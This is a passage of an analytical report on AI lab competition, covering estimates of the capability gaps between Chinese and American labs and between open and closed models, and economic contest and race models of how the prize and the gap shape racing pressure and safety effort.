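Open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which had estimated three months in October 2025. The average score gap in 2026 was 8 points, however, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month estimate is lower because Epoch uses a generous test for open models, counting one as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model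 to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight Chinese models four to seven months behind closed frontier models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

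The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government agency, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind leading American models and that the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of model. Epoch's index also places DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier, so the two assessments of that model match. But CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch's index. Measured by Kimi K2.6, China was only five months behind.

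Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, tend to show a larger gap. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. A developer can also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

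Some of the smallest published gaps are percentages, which are easy to misread. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, and near the top a couple of percentage points can represent a considerable difference in capability, so a 3 percent gap may still be a lead of several months.

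Chinese labs seemed to lose ground in the autumn of 2026. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do poorly, so part of this gap comes from the change in method. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

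Despite these disagreements, most estimates put Chinese labs four to nine months behind, while the two leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were too close to rank. If a narrow gap makes speed more valuable, OpenAI and Anthropic should feel much more pressure from each other than from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

### Why leads shrink

Catching up usually takes less computation than leading, because a follower can use better methods and skip experiments that others have shown to be useless. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 calculations to train V4 Pro, and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5, which has almost the same score. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

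Labs learn from published research and from seeing what rivals' products can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 4 points higher than o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had shown that the approach worked. But by then OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which scored 3 points higher than R1.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including what they learned from failed experiments that nobody publishes. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and, in 2025, Thinking Machines. In July 2026 the best model from Thinking Machines scored slightly above GPT-5, which was then 11 months old. A new company would struggle to get that close so quickly without experienced staff, though Thinking Machines also needed money and chips. Nobody seems to have measured how many months of its lead a lab loses when researchers leave.

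The leading American labs have access to similar chips, and a better chip from any of the main suppliers soon reaches several labs. A lab can still get ahead by reserving more capacity than its rivals, but it can't easily do so through exclusive access to a type of chip.

American export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to advanced chips. Some labs rented these chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia until the United States tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result, and says that DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Bloomberg Intelligence is more optimistic and thinks Chinese researchers are getting better at working with domestic chips. If the controls work, American labs' leads over Chinese labs should last longer, even while the American labs stay close to each other.

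Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers.

On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

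Distillation involves a delay, because a developer can't copy a model's answers before getting access to the model. The copy is also unlikely to be better overall than the original unless the developer adds other improvements. Distillation is therefore more useful for staying within a few months of the leader than for overtaking it.

Labs are trying to make their leads last longer. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and labs increasingly hide their models' detailed reasoning. If these defenses work, longer leads will make finishing first worth more. That could increase racing pressure among the leading labs, even though the defenses would slow the labs behind them.

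### Unreleased models

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include a mathematics system that Google had announced but not released, and that system has no score on the index.

Sometimes the public gets a restricted version of a lab's model. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with added guardrails, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 can pass questions on sensitive subjects, such as certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, to a weaker model. Tests of Fable 5 in those subjects could therefore understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with Mythos 5.

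Differences in how long labs wait before a release can hide a lead in every subject. Suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day. One finished its model five months earlier, and the other finished two months earlier. The public gap is zero, but the first lab is really three months ahead. More generally,

real lead = public lead + (leader's release delay − rival's release delay).

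A lab that releases its models as soon as they are ready may also look like the leader while a more cautious rival has a better model it hasn't released. The top two labs are less than a month apart in public, so even a small difference in release delays could change which one appears to lead.

A lab can still benefit from a hidden lead. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all report that their own models speed up their research. A lab can use a new model for research while testing it for release, so a delay that reduces sales needn't slow work on the next model.

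Rivals have to guess how large such a lead is. They may know more than the public does, through shared suppliers, investors and former employees, but they can still be wrong. A lab that overestimates its rival's private progress may hurry to close a gap that doesn't exist. Hidden progress also makes it harder for labs to slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Commercial pressure probably limits how long a lab can keep its best model private. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, and if it held back a finished model for six months, rivals could release a similar one first.

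## How prize and gap combine in contest models

Moonshot was about four months behind Anthropic in July 2026. The pressure this put on each lab depends on how much a four-month lead improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from all the rivals' efforts or arrival dates. They can use it to derive how the prize and the gap interact, and under what conditions the interaction disappears.

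### When the leader's effort is more effective

The best-known contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as in a raffle where every dollar spent buys a ticket. That share can also represent a lab's portion of a divided market. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a function of this family to split profits between two AI firms.

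Suppose lab A is ahead of lab B, and its better models and tools make each dollar it spends *a* times as effective as one of B's. If A spends x and B spends y, A's chance of winning is

p = ax / (ax + y).

A's expected profit is Vp − x, where V is the prize, and B's is V(1 − p) − y. Each lab keeps adding to its spending until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For A and B respectively, that happens when

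V × ay / (ax + y)² = 1 and V × ax / (ax + y)² = 1.

Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so the leader and the follower spend the same amount. Putting x in place of y gives

x = V × a / (1 + a)².

A's chance of winning, p, is then a / (1 + a), so each lab's spending also equals V × p × (1 − p). Spending is highest when the labs are equally likely to win.

| Leader's advantage (*a*) | Leader's chance of winning | Each lab's spending, prize of 100 | Each lab's spending, prize of 200 |
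|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 75% | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 18 |

When the prize is 100, doubling it adds 25 to each lab's spending if the labs are equally effective, but only 9 if the leader is nine times as effective as its rival. Starting from that ninefold advantage, making the labs equally effective without changing the prize adds 16. Making both changes adds 41, which is 16 more than the sum of their separate effects.

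The follower cuts back because its spending is unlikely to change the result. The leader cuts back because it expects the follower to do so, which requires some foresight. Economists call these cutbacks the discouragement effect. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) finds the expected drop in effort only among weaker contestants, and suggests that stronger ones may not have realized their opponents would ease off.

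With more than two labs, a weak one may drop out of the contest. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the solution for any number of unequal contestants, which reduces to the formula above when there are two. Two contestants always both spend something, but a third lab facing two equally matched rivals spends nothing if its effort is no more than half as effective as theirs.

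A contest organizer who wanted the contestants to work as hard as possible would try to make them more equal. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players who compete on several fronts at once. If the organizer can treat the players differently, the rule that produces the most effort may give the weaker one a head start.

All of this assumes that being ahead makes a lab's future effort more effective. A lead could instead consist of work already done. Suppose A's past work counts as h dollars of effort, but its new dollars are no better than B's. A's chance of winning becomes (x + h) / (x + h + y), and as long as h is less than a quarter of the prize, the labs' best choices are

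x + h = y = V / 4.

With a prize of 100 and a head start worth 10, the follower spends 25, just as it would in a level race, and the leader spends 15. Doubling the prize adds 25 to each lab's spending, the same as in a level race. The effect of the prize no longer depends on the gap, because the leader can substitute past work for new spending and the follower has no reason to be discouraged. The follower gives up only if the head start is worth at least as much as the prize.

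A lab whose models speed up its own research resembles the first case, since its lead makes every later month more productive. A lab resembles the second if its lead is only a finished model that rivals could match with a known amount of work. AI labs' leads probably combine both, so the interaction should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

### Measuring the gap in months

Outsiders estimate the gaps between AI labs in months, so it helps to have a contest success function that uses months directly. In a logit contest between two labs, the chance of winning is

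p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κg)),

where g is the lab's lead in months, or a negative number if it is behind. The contest sensitivity κ measures how strongly the chance of winning responds to being ahead. Each extra month multiplies a lab's odds (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) by e^κ. If κ is 0.075, a month improves the odds by 8 percent. If κ is 0.3, it improves them by 35 percent.

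When κ is zero, the prize is awarded by lottery regardless of who is ahead, and when κ is very large, the leading lab is almost certain to win. Gan uses this kind of contest and points out that only differences in arrival dates matter. If every lab finished a month earlier, no lab's chance of winning would change.

A small gain in time raises the chance of winning at a rate of κ × p × (1 − p) per month. Multiplying by the prize gives the value of a month:

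value of a month = V × κ × p × (1 − p).

This is the Tullock result with one extra factor, κ. The value is the same for the leader and the follower, because whatever chance one lab gains, the other loses. The table applies the formula to a prize of $100 billion.

| Gap | Value of a month, κ = 0.075 | Value of a month, κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.88 billion | $7.50 billion |
| 3 months | $1.85 billion | $6.17 billion |
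| 6 months | $1.78 billion | $3.65 billion |
| 12 months | $1.54 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 24 months | $0.91 billion | $0.02 billion |

These numbers are an illustration. The lower κ comes from Gan's scenario, and the higher one is simply four times as large.

A gap reduces racing pressure much more when being ahead is decisive. At the lower sensitivity, where a lead is less decisive, a full year's lead reduces the value of a month by less than a fifth, because the follower still has a 29 percent chance of winning. At the higher sensitivity, the same lead leaves the follower with less than a 3 percent chance and reduces the value of a month by 90 percent. Halving the value of a month takes a gap of almost two years at the lower sensitivity, but only six months at the higher one.

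The interaction between prize and gap varies with κ in the same way. If κ is 0.075, raising the prize from $100 billion to $200 billion adds $1.88 billion to the value of a month when the labs are level and $1.54 billion when they are a year apart, which is a small difference. If κ is 0.3, the same increase adds $7.5 billion when the labs are level and only $0.78 billion when they are a year apart.

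This weakens the earlier inference that OpenAI and Anthropic should feel much more pressure from each other than from Chinese labs. Moonshot was 4.4 months behind the leader in July 2026. In a two-lab contest with that gap, a month would be worth 97 percent as much as in a level race at the lower sensitivity, and 67 percent as much at the higher one. Whether a rival is close or somewhat distant matters a lot only if customers and investors strongly reward whoever is ahead.

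How much a lab spends to save time also depends on the cost of saving it, not only on its value. A lab hurries as long as saving another month costs less than that month is worth. If it has already rented every chip it can get, saving another month may cost so much that even a much larger prize hardly changes its speed.

### The first patent-race models

Economists studied similar questions long before AI labs existed, mostly through patent races, in which firms compete to be the first to make a discovery. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) introduced a model in which each firm pays for its research once, at the start. The research can succeed at any moment, and a larger investment makes success more likely in any given month. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

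A larger prize makes every firm invest more. Adding a rival makes each firm invest less, but the first discovery still tends to come sooner, because more firms are trying. If firms don't discount future profits, and their rate of success is proportional to their investment, Loury's race is a Tullock contest, which works like a raffle. With a prize of 100, two firms invest 25 each, for a total of 50, while three firms invest 22.2 each, for a total of 66.7.

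In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption so that firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. An additional rival then makes each firm work faster. The rival lowers the firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time the firm has to pay for a fast pace.

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that the two results are less contradictory than they appear, because a firm can spend faster and still spend less in total if the race ends sooner. In a version of Lee and Wilde's model with a prize of 100, no discounting and a running cost equal to half the square of effort, adding a third firm raises each firm's effort from 66.7 to 80 but lowers its expected total cost from 16.7 to 13.3. Vickers also combined upfront and running costs in one model and found that an additional rival could raise or lower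 a firm's effort.

AI labs have both upfront and running costs. Computing contracts that a lab can't cancel resemble the upfront cost in Loury's model, while researchers' salaries and cancellable computing resemble the running cost in Lee and Wilde's. Patent-race theory therefore gives good reason to expect a larger prize to speed up AI labs, but it leaves unclear whether having more labs would do the same.

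Economists can't use either model to study the effect of a gap, because no firm in them is ever ahead. A firm that has done research for five years without success is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that started this morning with the same budget. To study how leaders and followers behave, economists needed models in which past research affects a firm's chance of winning.

### Why a follower might give up

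*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes races in which a firm's chance of success grows with its experience. In the paper's first model, the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay in until the end. The follower then drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind and almost as likely to make the discovery.

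If both firms keep going, each will eventually have so much experience that continuing is worthwhile whatever the other does. The leader reaches that point first and will never quit after that. The follower would then lose money by continuing, so it would have to quit. A follower that foresees this does better to save its money by never starting.

This result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. In another of their models, the follower can get ahead because each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step at a low cost or two steps at more than double that cost. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins.

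- If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint.
- If one is a single step behind, it sometimes sprints and sometimes drops out. The leader sometimes sprints too, because a follower that sprinted against a slow leader would draw level.
- If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader continues at the cheap pace. Even by sprinting, the follower could not draw level before the leader noticed and responded.

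Suppose the cheap pace costs 5 per period and a sprint costs 15. If the firms are level, they sprint through the last six steps of the race when the prize is 100, and through the last twelve when it is 200. But once one firm is two steps behind, doubling the prize changes nothing, because the follower has already dropped out. This is an extreme case of how a gap can limit the effect of the prize.

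The longer firms take to see a rival's progress, the further behind a follower can be and still keep competing. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower competes, and with no delay, firms compete only when exactly level. Secrecy about unreleased models may therefore keep some AI labs in the race that would otherwise give up, since a lab that can improve unseen for several months has a real chance of overtaking a complacent leader.

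Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion for a race in which two players take turns and nothing is random. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any competition affects it only in the first stage.

In this model, whether a player is far enough ahead to discourage a rival depends on distance, but also on how efficiently each player makes progress, how patient it is and how highly it values the prize. A player further from the finish can still force its rival to quit if the rival knows that this player wants the prize badly enough to outdo any reasonable effort. Vickers argues that an established monopolist often has this advantage, since it would lose its monopoly if a newcomer won. Google might have it if a rival's AI threatened its search business, though it would then have to hurry less than an outsider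 might expect.

In these models, a follower readily drops out because second place pays nothing and quitting saves the cost of research. AI labs have much weaker reasons to quit, because a lab in second place still earns revenue and has to pay for its computing contracts whether or not it keeps racing. The models are therefore a better guide to whether a lab far behind will keep trying to be first than to whether it will stay in business.

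### Races with both leads and luck

In a more realistic race, firms could build up a lead, but luck would still matter. Vickers solved a model of such a race in which a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead of its rival, as in a tug-of-war. The harder a firm works, the sooner it is likely to finish its next stage, and its cost rises with the square of its effort. The table shows the solution for a prize of 100 when a firm needs a large lead to win.

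| Leader's advantage | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader finishes the next stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 30.5 | 30.5 | 50% |
| 1 stage | 30.5 | 15.2 | 67% |
| 2 stages | 15.2 | 3.8 | 80% |
| 3 stages | 3.8 | 0.5 | 89% |

At any given gap, effort is proportional to the prize. Doubling the prize therefore adds 61 to the firms' combined effort when they are level, 19 when they are two stages apart and only 4 when they are three stages apart. As the gap widens, the follower cuts its effort much more than the leader does, but it never stops entirely because it could still get lucky.

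The model has no discounting, so a firm without a rival would have no reason to hurry. All the effort in the table therefore comes from racing, a pressure that an AI lab would not face without competitors.

Few real competitions end when one competitor gets far enough ahead, so Vickers also examined a race to complete a fixed number of stages. Effort in this race depends on the distance to the finish as well as the gap between the firms. With a prize of 100, two firms that are level each exert an effort of 29.9 with three stages left, 35.9 with two and 66.7 with one. A firm with one stage left exerts an effort of only 17 if its rival still has three to go.

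This could matter for AI labs that believe recursive self-improvement is near. Two tied labs should hurry more if they expect a decisive breakthrough next year than if they expect it in ten years, even if the prize is the same. Racing pressure could therefore rise because labs believe the finish is closer, even if the measured gap doesn't change.

In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader also works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. In the paper's second model, this holds only under certain conditions. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

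The leader works harder in these races because it has more to protect. In the tug-of-war, a firm two stages ahead has a valuable position to lose, while a firm two stages behind would gain little from one success because it would still be behind. By contrast, the two labs in the Tullock contest spend the same amount because they choose their effort once and the whole prize depends on that choice.

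### When the follower works harder

A follower can have a stronger reason to work hard than the leader if past work gives the leader a cushion, as in the head-start example. The same can happen when firms compete for one innovation after another and earn profits along the way. Each firm's incentive then depends on how much the next innovation would raise its profits.

Vickers modeled two firms that compete for a series of better technologies, where one firm starts with lower production costs. If the firms undercut each other on price, the leader always gains more from winning the next technology than the follower would. A leader that wins can charge a higher price because its rival is even further behind, while a follower that wins still faces the old leader, a stronger rival. The leader therefore keeps winning and the gap grows, a pattern economists call increasing dominance.

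If the firms compete less fiercely and each innovation is modest, the follower may have more to gain than the leader. The lead then tends to pass back and forth, which economists call action-reaction. The changes of leader on Epoch AI's index look more like action-reaction, but OpenAI's long runs in first place don't fit that pattern well. We also can't tell from a ranking how hard each lab was working.

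*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) similarly compares profits before and after an innovation to explain why competition can either encourage or discourage research. In its model, firms advance one step at a time, so a follower has to catch up before it can take the lead.

Suppose, for example, that two firms are level and earn 10 each. If one gets a step ahead, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Getting ahead is then worth 20 to a level firm, and catching up is worth 10 to a follower. If fiercer price competition cuts the profits of level firms from 10 to 2, while a leader still earns 30, the value of getting ahead rises to 28 and the value of catching up falls to 2.

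More competition makes firms that are level with their rivals work harder to escape it, and discourages firms that are behind. It also changes how many industries are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries stay level and more competition mostly encourages innovation. When competition is already fierce, level firms soon separate, so more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and further competition reduces innovation. The relationship between competition and innovation is therefore an inverted U.

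Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and took lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation peaked where margins averaged about 5 percent of sales. Because innovation can also affect competition, they used privatizations, European trade reforms and antitrust decisions to isolate changes in competition that had other causes, and they found the same shape. It also appeared when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

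Two other findings fit the model and bear more directly on prize and gap. The average technological distance between leaders and followers was larger where competition was stronger, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were nearly level. But the study compared industries by their profit margins and counted patents, so it can't show how many months faster a firm moves when its rival gets closer.

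In the model, the prize can also depend on the gap. In the example, the market didn't grow, but getting ahead became more valuable because staying level became less profitable. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic could have the same effect if customers would still pay much more for a clearly better model. Both labs would then have a stronger reason to hurry, while labs further behind would gain less by catching up.

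## How the race affects safety effort

A lab under racing pressure can buy more chips, or it can skip some of the testing that delays a release. The contest models in the previous section cover only the first response, because in those models effort costs money but creates no danger. In other models, each competitor decides once how much safety to give up for speed.

### Spending a lead on safety

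*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

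A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity serves as the prize in this model because it is the difference between the team's payoff when it succeeds and its payoff when a rival does.

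Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s_top, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s_top − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with roughly that probability. If it accepts defeat instead, it receives 1 − e whenever the leader's AI succeeds, which is worth (1 − e) × s_top on average. The second team is indifferent between the two when

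s_top − Δ = (1 − e) × s_top, which gives s_top = Δ / e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, the leader chooses complete safety.

The lead has the same units as safety, so it can be converted into months. For example, if complete precautions would delay a lab by ten months, a four-month lead equals 0.4. The table shows the chance of disaster assuming that ten-month delay.

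| Lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 month | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Enmity and the length of the lead have an interaction effect on the chance of disaster. With an eight-month lead and an enmity of 0.4, the chance is zero. It stays at zero if only enmity doubles or only the lead halves, but rises to 50 percent if both happen.

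The interaction reverses once safety has started to fall. With a four-month lead and an enmity of 0.4, doubling enmity or halving the lead adds 50 points to the risk, but doing both adds only 75. After the first change, the leader has already given up half its safety and has less left to cut. A large prize and a narrow gap therefore reinforce each other when a safe race first becomes dangerous, and partly substitute for each other after that.

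These percentages are much too high to take literally, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. If it did so only 10 percent of the time, the second team would give up all its precautions to win, at almost any level of enmity, and the leader could take only as many precautions as its lead allowed. A leader four months ahead would use those four months for precautions, which would leave a 6 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the prize would change nothing, because the second team was already willing to drop every precaution, but the gap between the teams would matter as much as before.

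### What teams know and how many compete

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas to a race in which enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
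|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose precautions suited to an average race. When every team's capability is known, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. A long lead in another race can't offset this, because safety has a maximum of 1. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak.

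If enmity is low and capability matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if teams know both capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 50 percent, if neither team knows either capability.

These teams choose only once, which is why this seems to conflict with the earlier point that hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh note that such a model leaves out the chance to observe a rival over time and coordinate with it. A lab has a reason to cut testing if it learns that its rival is close, but it also has a reason to slow down if it can see its rival doing so.

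Extra teams usually increase the danger. When capabilities are public, the best two teams tend to be closer together if there are more teams. In the example, the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When teams know nothing about capabilities, extra teams lower each team's chance of winning. Each team's own carelessness is then less likely to matter, so it gives up more safety.

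As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful.

### When safety helps a lab compete

In the model, precautions only delay a lab, but in practice some also improve the product. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so a lab that prevents this may win customers. Research on making AI systems follow instructions can also make them more useful.

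If these benefits cancel half the competitive disadvantage of safety, the leader's safety level doubles, up to the limit of 1. With a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, it rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If the benefits cancelled all of the disadvantage, labs would have no reason to cut safety. But customers mainly reward safety they can notice. They have little reason to pay more for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and those tests still take time.

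Legal liability could help too. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay damages equal to the value of a successful AI. In the same example, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.78, because the second team now has much more to lose from a reckless win. This works only if the team can pay and courts still exist to enforce payment. Liability is therefore better suited to serious accidents than to the extinction-level disasters that worry many AI researchers.

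Another objection is that slowing down may not improve safety much. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this argument, although the paper opposes racing. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and these models can also do some of the research. If safety progress depends mostly on having better models, a lab that develops them more slowly also learns more slowly how to make them safe. This is a good reason to doubt that every month of delay is equally useful, but a weaker reason to skip tests on a model that already exists.

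### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

If the winner gives away a share τ of its profits, winning becomes less valuable compared with losing. The effect also depends on how much the companies like the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues measure this with a "donation enmity" d, which is 0 if a company values a donation as much as its own profits and 1 if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity between companies by

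(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d).

In the race with a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is only 0.25. If donation enmity is 0.2 and the winner gives away half its profits, enmity falls to 0.44 and the leader's safety rises to 0.45. A pledge to give away 79 percent of profits makes the leader completely safe.

The winner also benefits from the larger pledge. Without a clause, its expected payoff is 0.25, since its AI causes a disaster three times out of four. With the clause, it rises to 0.84, because the AI always succeeds and the company likes most of what its donations achieve. If the companies disliked the donations as much as a rival's victory, complete safety would require a 94 percent pledge, and the winner would be no better off than without the clause.

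Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause could take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no company could benefit from a safer race without making the pledge. But the winner would still have to keep its pledge, and a company whose AI earned it enormous profits might also have enough power to obstruct the courts. The clause is therefore least reliable in a winner-take-all race, where it would help most.

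### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A lab can also reduce its safety effort by moving researchers and chips to other work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

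In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, and a simplified example shows one reason why. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of all spending on speed, and the value of winning is proportional to the winner's own spending on safety. If a firm is one of two equal firms, spending 1 percent more on speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent. If it is one of ten, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.9 percent, because its own spending makes up less of the total. Spending 1 percent more on safety raises the value of winning by 1 percent in both cases, so firms in a crowded race put a larger share of their resources into speed.

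The table shows what equal firms would do with 60 units of resources in total.

| Firms | Each firm's resources | Each firm's safety spending | Total speed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.2 | 28.4 |

Most of the fall in each firm's safety spending comes from dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. If five firms divided their resources in the same proportions as two firms do, each would spend 8 on safety, and the extra competition lowers this only to 6.7. Labs could avoid some of the loss from dividing the pool by sharing their safety research. Real labs don't have a fixed pool. Investors can add money when a new lab enters, although they can't quickly add advanced chips.

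Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in an earlier model. In that model, any firm's product can cause the catastrophe, and the least careful firm determines the risk. A firm that is more careful than the least careful one can take less care without adding to the risk, so all firms end up equally careless.

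The gain from becoming slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to

α × π × (N − 1) / N²,

where N is the number of firms, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly a better product improves the chance of winning. The last factor is 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A rivalry between two firms is the most dangerous as long as winning is worth much less than avoiding a catastrophe. With many firms, a slightly better product is less likely to decide who wins.

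The two results are compatible because extra firms have different effects in the two models. In the later model, they leave each firm with fewer resources for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of safety is that it makes a firm less competitive. Merging labs should therefore increase safety effort if safety work is expensive and hard to share. It could reduce safety effort if it leaves two evenly matched rivals whose customers care mostly about which lab has the better AI model.

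Polborn's formula also multiplies the prize by how decisive a lead is (α), as the logit contest did. If α is high enough, every firm drops all its restrictions, even when winning is worth only a tiny fraction of the loss from a catastrophe.

### Racing when nobody expects to gain

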